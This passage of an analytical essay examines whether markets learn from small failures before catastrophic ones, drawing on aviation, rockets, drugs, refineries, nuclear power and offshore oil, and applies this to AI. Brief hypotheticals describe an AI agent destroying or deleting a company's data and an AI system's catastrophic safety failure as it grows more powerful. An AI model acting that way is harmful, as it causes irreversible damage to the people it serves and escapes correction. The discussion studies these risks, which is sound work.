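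This conclusion depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster is equally likely to come to light however many sectors use the technology. They call this a simplification, but argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), by contrast, finds that if people learn about AI's harms by using it, this generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption can be reversed.

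Both can be right about different harms. Validation missed the faults in Epic's sepsis tool, and hospital use exposed them, so waiting would not have helped much. Developers may be able to test for some dangerous capabilities in a laboratory before release, and then waiting for the results is worthwhile. The irreversible pilot does reasonably well either way, but only if it is small and its harm does not spread beyond it.

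### Harm that people notice late

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone knows about the disaster as soon as it strikes. The CrowdStrike outage was similarly obvious because computers would not start, but many harms are harder to notice.

From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then teenagers or young adults. The decision to prescribe DES was reversible, since doctors could stop at once, but they could not undo the doses that patients had taken over three decades.

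Such a delay can remove the whole benefit of being able to withdraw. In the two-period example, suppose the company can withdraw the technology at any time, but the harm appears only after the second period. The company then has no reason to withdraw in time, and the release is worth 4, the same as if it were irreversible. The one-tenth pilot is worth only 2.2, because the company learns nothing from it before expanding.

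When a product spreads quickly, a delay in noticing its faults exposes more people to harm. If the number of users doubles every year and people take three years to notice a fault, eight times as many people are exposed by then as when the fault first appeared. The product may also have become hard to remove. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it may be impossible to reverse this even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. If they do, a later change of policy would help new pupils but would not give former pupils their school years back.

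### Failures that destroy the means of correction

A fault can disable the system needed to fix it. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander, which landed on Mars in July 1976. Its engineers could not visit it, so they had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to preserve its ageing battery. The new code accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

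Engineers spent months sending commands to Viking Lander 1, based on detailed studies of what might have gone wrong. In April 1983, JPL, the NASA laboratory responsible for the lander, announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* that the engineers had concluded they could not re-establish contact. They still planned to listen on 5 May, when the lander would first try to transmit automatically.

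The loss of the Viking lander was modest, since its main mission had ended in 1976 and, according to NASA, it was by then sending back weather reports. The loss was irreversible for the lander, but NASA could apply the lesson to its next spacecraft. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about another lost NASA probe, which was a single attempt for the people who had staked their careers on it but not for humanity. His main point is that the radio link never made Viking as accessible as a car in a garage. Engineers could use the link to repair many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. He uses the case in a wider argument about superintelligent AI.

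The CrowdStrike update also disabled the usual means of correction. Falcon starts early when Windows starts, so a crash in Falcon could stop a computer before it downloaded a corrected file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply the fix by hand to each computer unless they could automate it. Unlike Viking's engineers, though, they could physically reach the machines.

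A market can also lose its means of correcting mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that would cause this by destroying data on a catastrophic scale, but an incident that does moderate immediate damage could have the same effect, for example by wiping out the records that show what went wrong.

### How size becomes irreversibility

Irreversibility, rather than size, stops learning, but only when it affects the people who would make the corrections. Herzberg's death was permanent, but other people still had the knowledge and means to change the cars.

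Size alone can make a release not worthwhile without reducing what the company learns from it. Multiplying every figure in the two-period example by a thousand leaves the ranking of the choices unchanged, but raising only the possible loss, from 30 to 50 a period, changes it. One period of full use is then worth −2, and a reversible release is worth 6, which is less than the 8 from waiting for the truth to emerge. The company would still discover a bad technology after one period and withdraw it, but the expected loss would exceed the value of what it learned.

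A loss can also be so large that it becomes irreversible, either through ruin or by overwhelming the people who would repair the damage. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to the CrowdStrike recovery, and more than 99 per cent of the world's Windows computers were still working. If most of those computers had crashed, the engineers would have had to restore many of the machines they needed for the repairs. An update that erased disks instead of crashing Windows could have reached the same 8.5 million devices, and any customer without a separate backup would have lost its data for good.

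A dollar limit is a good test of bounded damage only when money can repair the harm and somebody has the money. Otherwise, the test has to be whether people outside the incident would notice the harm in time, understand its cause and still be able to change the product. A product can fail this test even when the damage in dollars is quite low, if the harm stays hidden for years or the first serious fault disables the only way of fixing it.

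## Do small failures teach how to prevent large ones?

If people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, a market that survives its small failures also becomes better protected against large ones, and a long run of cases like Moffatt's would be reassuring. But if they learn only how to prevent the same kind of small failure, companies may become very good at avoiding wrong refund advice and no better at avoiding a disaster. Most of the evidence comes from industries much older than AI.

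### The case for small losses

The management scholar Sim Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, recommended a "strategy of small losses". Success makes people complacent, and a very large loss makes them defensive because they worry about blame. A small loss can get their attention without frightening them. According to a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, failure probably sets off some processes that help individuals learn and others that stop them, and which are stronger depends on the circumstances.

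Sitkin thought only some small losses were useful. Psych Safety, a website on workplace culture, lists his five conditions for an "intelligent" failure. It must be modest in scale and result from a carefully planned action whose outcome was uncertain. People must respond to it quickly, and it must happen in a field they know well enough to understand what went wrong. Moffatt's loss was modest, but Air Canada had not planned to learn from it and took about three months to admit that the chatbot's reply was misleading.

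Managers often make the mistake of trying to prevent every failure. McGrath, who writes on business strategy, blames this partly on quality programmes such as Six Sigma, which aim to remove all variation from a process.

Sitkin's conditions describe when a failure teaches something. They leave open whether the lesson applies to anything bigger than the failure itself.

### What airlines learned from their mishaps

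*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, using National Transportation Safety Board records of 1,346 accidents and incidents. Under US rules, an aviation accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects safety or could affect it. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, turbulence and poor maintenance. The researchers tested whether an airline's events in the previous three years, with recent ones counting for more, predicted its rate of events per 100,000 departures.

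Airlines with more past events had slightly fewer later ones, after allowing for size, age and profits, but the variety of causes was a stronger predictor. Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes from four different categories scores 1.39. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against a sample average of about 4. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of past events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

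An airline executive gave a possible reason why dissimilar accidents might teach an airline more than similar ones. His company had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to refit covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline examined them together and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If one accident had repeated the other, the airline might have blamed a careless pilot and looked no further.

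This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether small events help prevent large ones. Haunschild and Sullivan pool accidents and incidents in some models, and in others predict accidents from past accidents or incidents from past incidents. They don't test whether incidents help prevent accidents, and fatal accidents were too rare to analyse separately.

Their results on severity are also mixed. Overall, airlines with more severe past events went on to have more events, perhaps because badly run airlines have worse accidents. Among airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft, those with more severe past events went on to have fewer. The largest airlines seemed to learn little from the variety of their own mishaps and more from the industry's accumulated experience, which may include better technology and tighter regulation.

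### What rocket launchers learned from theirs

Rocket launches are easier to study because failures are common and hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared what organisations learned from successful and failed launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they covered more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's chance of another failure varied with its record.

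Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record. The researchers estimated that organisations kept 89 per cent of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34 per cent of what they learned from a success. At those rates, about 70 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, compared with about 4 per cent of the knowledge from a success. The researchers inferred these rates from how quickly old launches stopped predicting the outcomes of new ones, rather than measuring knowledge directly.

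Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure influenced how much organisations learned from it. According to strategy+business, organisations learned little from small failures or from near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not. This complicates the strategy of learning from small losses, because organisations may learn least from the failures they can most easily withstand.

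During the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis in 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003 foam broke off again during the launch of Columbia, and this time the damage led to the destruction of the shuttle and the deaths of its seven crew members. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai explained that NASA had done little after the Atlantis launch because it counted the flight as a success. He advised organisations to study their small failures instead of waiting for large ones.

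In studies of this kind, luck can look like learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* sets out the usual method, which predicts the chance of failure from the number of earlier successes and failures. Suppose many organisations make two launches each and learn nothing. Among those with exactly one failure, every organisation that failed the first time succeeded the second time. If researchers compare each organisation only with its own average, they will conclude that failure improves performance. Haunschild and Sullivan considered a similar explanation for one of their results and thought it unlikely, because the effect appeared only in accidents with a single cause. Failures plausibly teach more than successes, but a figure as exact as 89 per cent deserves less trust.

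### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers have concluded from accident ratios that a company can reduce serious injuries by reducing minor accidents and near misses. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with serious injuries at the top.

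Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records are not available. A more basic problem is that Heinrich was describing groups of similar accidents, while companies have applied his figures to all their accidents together. If 330 people trip on the same broken stair, it is largely luck who breaks a hip, and repairing the stair prevents the broken hip along with the bruises. Repairing it would not prevent accidents that have nothing to do with stairs. A company would have some ratio of small to large accidents even if their causes were entirely separate.

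Suppose a chemical plant records 100 minor events a year. Ninety-five are slips, cuts and strains, none of which can cause an explosion. The other five are overfilled vessels, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing one, so the plant has about a 5 per cent chance of an explosion each year. A safety campaign that halves the slips, cuts and strains almost halves the total number of events but leaves the risk of an explosion at about 5 per cent. If engineers instead prevent two of the five overfills, the total falls only from 100 to 98, but the risk of an explosion falls to about 3 per cent. A manager who judged the two efforts by the total would prefer the campaign, even though only the engineers' work reduces the risk of an explosion.

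### Texas City

BP made a mistake of this kind at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. In 2004 the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, even though three workers died there that year.

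BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had wrongly taken improving personal-injury rates as evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. It depends on working alarms, well-maintained equipment and safe designs, while handrails, gloves and careful driving prevent most everyday injuries. A company can therefore reduce everyday injuries for years while its alarms and pipes get worse.

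The refinery did have small failures that could have warned its managers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that the same vent stack had released flammable vapour in eight serious events between 1994 and 2004. It also found that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most recent start-ups. These events had the same causes as the explosion, but managers were tracking the injury rate, which the events barely affected because they hurt few people.

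Texas City was not unusual in this. According to Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003), many disasters have happened because organisations ignored earlier incidents that should have warned them. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, published a standard for counting leaks and other process failures in tiers, from the most serious releases down to weaknesses in routine maintenance. The tiers still form a triangle, but they all cover the same family of hazards.

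### How aviation uses near misses

Aviation has had more success with small warnings, although it began by failing to share one. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

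In 1976 the US government started a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others could report such events. NASA runs it, so staff do not send their reports to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing the information. The FAA also generally waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Without this protection, many pilots would have good reason not to report their mistakes.

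In a news investigation, Houston, McClure and Crowe described thousands of reports about near misses, bad communications and equipment failures. In one, a co-pilot flying into San Diego looked to his right and found that "the window was full of the S3", a Navy jet. The two aircraft passed within about 100 feet of each other. A second or two probably separated this event from a mid-air collision, so anything that prevents such near misses also helps to prevent collisions.

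The reports are useful only if someone can interpret them. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety investigators, describes the rules that make it easier for staff to report errors and the rules of thumb investigators use to interpret brief lapses.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, found that airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They learned from near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). They paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, but less attention to events that had not yet caused one, such as a plane that kept rolling on the runway when it should have stopped (Claims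 Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). Madsen still thought that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry.

Near misses also become more important as an industry gets safer. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that as airlines have fewer accidents and serious incidents, they can learn less from them, and recommends that airlines study ordinary flights as well.

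### When a small failure is a warning

Texas City and aviation differ mainly in whether the small failures people watched had the same causes as the large ones. BP could not have learned about the danger of overfilling a tower from cuts and strains, but it could have from earlier overfills. Even when the causes are the same, people may not learn from the small failure. Loose foam damaged both Atlantis and Columbia, but NASA learned little until the second time because nobody was hurt the first time.

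The value of small failures also depends on how many a hazard produces before a large one. Suppose each failure from a hazard has a chance e of becoming a disaster. On average, (1 − e)/e harmless failures will come before the first disaster. If e is 1 per cent, the average is 99 warnings, and the disaster comes without warning only one time in a hundred. If e is 50 per cent, the average is one warning, and half of the time there is none. Near misses between aircraft are useful to investigators because they greatly outnumber collisions. CrowdStrike's faulty update was near the other extreme, because earlier detection rules never used the 21st field and the first one that did crashed millions of computers.

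For AI, this means that the causes of small incidents are more informative than their number. If the same weakness makes a chatbot invent refund rules and an AI agent delete a company's records, fixing the chatbot may help protect the records. But we can learn almost nothing from invented refund rules about whether criminals could use a capable model to attack a power grid. AI developers turn their own incidents into tests for later systems, and these tests work best for failures that resemble past ones.

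### The doomed rock climber

Fixing small failures might not help, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can even make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will only let her climb higher before she falls. If she falls now she may break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up she may die. They conclude that it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

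The AI version has four premises: an AI system is sure to have a safety failure at some point; the more powerful it is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome; safety measures raise its expected power at that first failure; and we should not do things that we expect to make the outcome worse. By this reasoning, a repair after a small failure is like chalk, because it keeps people using the system until it is powerful enough to do much more harm.

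Cappelen and his co-authors count an event as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to every safety measure. For example, they say that sterilising surgical instruments and using airline maintenance checklists don't increase danger over time.

They reject the reply that people learn from failures, for two reasons. First, if their argument is right about one climb, it applies equally to the others, so repeating the process doesn't help. Second, they doubt that people could learn fast enough, because any safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions, and the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety usually kept pace with danger, they argue, a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems were very powerful.

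An example with invented numbers helps to test this. A system passes through ten stages of increasing power. A failure does 1 unit of harm at stage 1, 4 units at stage 2, and so on up to 100 units at stage 10. Each stage has a 50 per cent chance of failure without a safety measure and a 10 per cent chance with it.

| What happens after the first failure | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with the measure |
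|---|---|---|
| Development stops for good | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| Development continues and nobody learns | 192.5 | 38.5 |
| Development continues and the risk falls to 5 per cent a stage | 24.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row, the philosophers are right. The safety measure more than triples the expected harm, even though the system has about a one in three chance of completing all ten stages without a failure. In the second row, they are badly wrong, because the system keeps growing and failing, and the measure prevents four fifths of the failures at every stage. In the third row, an early failure is slightly better because the lesson comes while the system is still weak.

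So the argument against safety measures works only if an early failure stops development or teaches people something the measures would not have. This conflicts with the philosophers' doubts about learning. Their claim that repetition changes nothing fits a climber who falls to the ground and starts again from the bottom, but a company whose AI system fails usually repairs it and continues from the same level of power. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that a small disaster might prompt people to take precautions against a larger one, which is the kind of learning they doubt. The evidence from rockets and airlines suggests that people often learn little from small failures. If that holds for AI, the second row is closer to the truth than the third.

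Some evidence supports a milder version of their worry. Haunschild and Sullivan found that the causes of airline accidents became more varied between 1983 and 1997. One explanation they offer is that the industry had already fixed the simple causes, leaving complicated combinations that are harder to predict. Yet fixing the simple causes did not make flying more dangerous overall. American Airlines' accident rate, for example, fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86.

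Cappelen and colleagues concede that some repairs might also make later failures less damaging. Their example is fixing handles to the rock instead of giving the climber chalk. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can grab them on the way down if she falls from higher up. CrowdStrike made both kinds of repair after its outage. It added a check that prevents one particular fault, and it began releasing new rules to a small group of computers first, which limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of yet.

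## How did industries with catastrophic accidents come to be regulated?

The airlines that learned from their accidents did so under federal safety rules, so their record alone cannot show how much the market contributed. Economists have tried to measure the market's part with event studies, which compare a company's share price after bad news with the rest of the stock market. If the shares lose more value than the accident itself will cost the company, investors must expect further losses, such as from losing customers or paying higher insurance premiums.

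### What a crash costs an airline

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) studied 56 fatal airline accidents between 1964 and 1987, 34 of them caused by pilot error. According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, the airline's shares fell after the pilot-error crashes by about 1.6 per cent in one day and 2.3 per cent in two, an average loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Airlines carry insurance for the aircraft and for victims' claims, so most of this fall reflects what investors expected to happen later. Higher insurance premiums explain a third to a half of the fall.

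In the other 22 accidents the airline was not at fault, and its shares fell by about half as much. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. Rose is more cautious, because the second estimate is so imprecise that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

Airline passengers reacted weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this estimate is barely statistically significant.

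The market's reaction is also hard to separate from the regulator's. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 per cent of its market value in four days, and another 10 per cent when the FAA, the aviation regulator, grounded every DC-10. Travellers on 18 routes did not systematically avoid the aircraft in the following months. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, ten years later, the manufacturer's shares barely moved. Rose suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting more to what the FAA might require than to damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

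So markets do discipline airlines, but only slightly. An airline can survive losing 2 per cent of its value, which satisfies the condition for market correction, but a loss that small is a weak incentive if safety is expensive.

### What a recall costs a manufacturer

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found larger penalties when they studied drug recalls and 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. Shareholders lost much more than the cost of destroying the drugs or repairing the cars, and a drug recall reduced the company's value by roughly 6 per cent. Rivals' share prices fell too, which suggests that investors thought worse of the whole industry.

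Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little reliable evidence of losses. Carmakers' share prices tended to rebound about a week after a recall. Lasting losses were concentrated at Chrysler, which was financially weak, and in 1977 and 1978, when regulators were enforcing the rules vigorously.

*Product Recalls and Security Prices* supports the basic finding with a much larger sample, the 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. Shares in the recalling company fell, while rivals' shares rose briefly, as they should if investors expect customers to switch. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic estimates from such reactions that reputation makes up 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. In his model that is too little to make firms careful enough, so he proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha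 and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, find that among 27 carmakers, larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer later recalls, which suggests that sellers do learn something.

All of this evidence comes from products whose failures people could see and trace, and often a government agency had made the fault public. Accidents in the four industries below showed what happens when such an agency is missing or weak.

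### Drugs

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour and appearance but did not test for toxicity, and no law required it to do so. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, within weeks of going on sale.

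The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so it was mislabelled. Massengill paid a fine of $26,100, about $250 for each death, and stayed in business for decades. The market could not have prevented the deaths, because neither doctors nor patients could recognise the poison before someone took it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

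That law protected most Americans from thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal launched the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the applicant for better safety data until the news from Europe arrived. The applicant had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American births. Kelsey's delay shows the value of waiting while other people's experience reveals whether a technology is good or bad.

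Grünenthal survived as well. It agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million Deutschmarks, but the injured children needed support for life. By 1997 that money had run out and the German government was paying the pensions alone. In Britain, angry shareholders and threats of a boycott did push Distillers, the whisky company that had sold the drug there, to raise its offer to about £20 million in 1973, more than eleven years after the drug was withdrawn.

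The US Congress responded to thalidomide with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They could not sell it until the FDA had actively approved it.

### Aviation

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. They collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on the two planes. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, and each crew was responsible for seeing and avoiding the other.

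Both airlines could afford the loss and continued flying, but neither could fix the underlying fault, which was the lack of a national system of radar and controllers. No airline could sell such a system to its own passengers alone. A passenger who switched from TWA to United would have flown through the same airspace, and an airline that trained its pilots perfectly would still have depended on how well other pilots were trained.

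Congress voted money for the system, but civil and military aircraft still answered to separate authorities. In the spring of 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, created a single agency with authority over the country's airspace and aviation safety rules.

### Nuclear power

The United States passed a law on catastrophic nuclear accidents before one had happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that a severe accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers together would cover only $60 million per plant. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they would not build reactors on those terms.

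The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public money to the insurers' $60 million and capped everyone's total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. In the worst case, victims would have been guaranteed about 8 per cent of the estimated property damage. Because reactor owners would not have had to pay for damage above the cap, they had less incentive to prevent the largest accidents. From 1975 Congress replaced the public money in stages with a levy that all reactor owners must pay after an accident at any one plant. Some people have suggested a similar arrangement for AI.

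On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the Pennsylvania crew.

Little radiation escaped in the Three Mile Island accident, and most studies have found no measurable effect on health. Insurers paid the public's claims from the cover that the Price-Anderson Act required. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, faced much larger losses than its neighbours. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the company had $300 million of property insurance. It stopped paying dividends, came close to bankruptcy, and finished the clean-up only with help from other utilities, the state and the federal government.

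After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans. The utilities responded by founding their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the end of that year.

### Offshore oil

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress had passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, an offshore operator had to pay the full cost of cleanup but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as lost fishing income. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or to breaches of federal safety rules.

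BP waived the $75 million cap. Within two months it set aside $20 billion for claims, and it eventually spent roughly $65 billion on the disaster, including fines, clean-up and damages hundreds of times larger than the cap. By late June 2010 its shares had lost more than half their value, and it cancelled its dividend and sold businesses to raise cash. No airline in Mitchell and Maloney's sample faced market discipline on that scale.

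The victims were lucky that a large company had drilled the well. The law never required an offshore operator to show that it could pay more than $150 million, so a much smaller company could have caused the same spill and gone bankrupt in the first week. After the accident, the government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety. It also set stricter rules for well design and for blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. But Congress did not pass a proposal to raise the liability cap to $10 billion, and the government has since raised it only in line with inflation.

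### Can an industry inspect itself?

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with codes on pollution, accidents and emergency planning. The association did not check independently whether members followed the codes, and it did not penalise those that broke them.

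King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. They used federal data on toxic releases to compare member and non-member companies before and after the programme began, allowing for factors such as size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox inferred that poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it asked for.

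They measured routine pollution, not catastrophic accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care cut the chance of an accident at members' plants by about two thirds. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much routine pollution costs the company nothing. If so, voluntary codes help most where the firm already bears much of the loss and least where q is close to zero.

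The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had sanctions from the start. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes INPO's success to the utilities' belief, after Three Mile Island, that another accident anywhere might close every plant in the country. A badly run reactor was therefore a financial threat to every other owner, which gave them a reason to interfere.

The utilities also had the means to put pressure on one another. INPO sends teams, including engineers from other utilities, to inspect each plant every couple of years and grade it. Once a year, its president told a meeting of the utilities' chief executives how their plants compared. Poor grades could raise a plant's insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer required membership in INPO and took account of its ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up this system with its power to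 shut a reactor.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on that last power. Its inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's peer pressure was effective after the closure. INPO told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives left in 1988.

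Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Federal rules were changing at the same time, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone. Unlike companies in most industries, the utilities were mostly regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share embarrassing information with little risk of losing business.

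### What the four cases have in common

Money alone could not repair the harm, and the people harmed had little chance to protect themselves beforehand. Patients could not test the elixir, passengers could not see the other aircraft, and fishing crews on the Gulf did not choose BP's contractors. After the accidents, new rules in three of the industries moved some of the checks to before anyone was harmed, through drug approval, air traffic control and well-design standards. Nuclear plants already needed a federal licence, and regulators made its conditions stricter after Three Mile Island.

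None of these changes happened because a seller was ruined. Massengill, Grünenthal, both airlines and BP all survived, and General Public Utilities survived narrowly. Markets can therefore fail to correct a danger even when companies can still pay and redesign their products. Drug sellers learned only after patients had been irreversibly harmed, and airlines had nothing to redesign until someone took charge of the airspace.

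Disasters do not reliably lead to the rules economists would recommend, and regulation addressed different problems in different industries. Drug buyers lacked information, so the law made manufacturers produce it. Airlines had no way to coordinate, so the federal government provided one. Nuclear operators could not get enough insurance, so the government provided it and also limited their liability, which did more for the industry's growth than for its safety. In the oil industry, liability was already capped, and the cap remained after the largest accident.

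### Fear, lobbying and the market's continuing role

A sceptic can explain the same history by politics. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and outrage over the elixir got it passed. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market, yet the best-known part of the 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. Its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had begun by investigating drug prices. Three Mile Island physically hurt almost nobody, but it frightened the country. By contrast, about 38,000 Americans died on the roads in 1956, the year of the Grand Canyon collision, and Congress did not pass a comprehensive vehicle safety law until 1966.

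Industry also got much of what it asked for, including a cap on liability for nuclear manufacturers. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, who co-wrote the recall study, argued that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half while saving patients little money on ineffective ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the drop the law caused.

These points weaken the claim that regulation arrives when it is needed and in the right form, but they do not show that markets would have solved the problems. Whatever the senators' motives for voting for the law, patients were no better able to detect diethylene glycol in 1938 than in 1937.

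Markets also remained important after regulation. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules, and Rose reports that the accident rate was 54 per cent lower in the following decade than in the one before. Competition did not undo the safety gains, although it affected which airlines were careful. An airline whose operating margin rose by five percentage points (say, from 5 to 10 per cent) had over 15 per cent fewer fatal accidents the following year, other things being equal.

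Small commuter airlines show the effects of both regulation and reputation. The FAA tightened their rules in 1978, and the passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. But commuter airlines that flew under the Allegheny name had matched the big carriers' safety record even though the rest of their sector was far behind. Allegheny had a reputation to protect, which gave it a reason to supervise its small partners.

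### AI in December 2026

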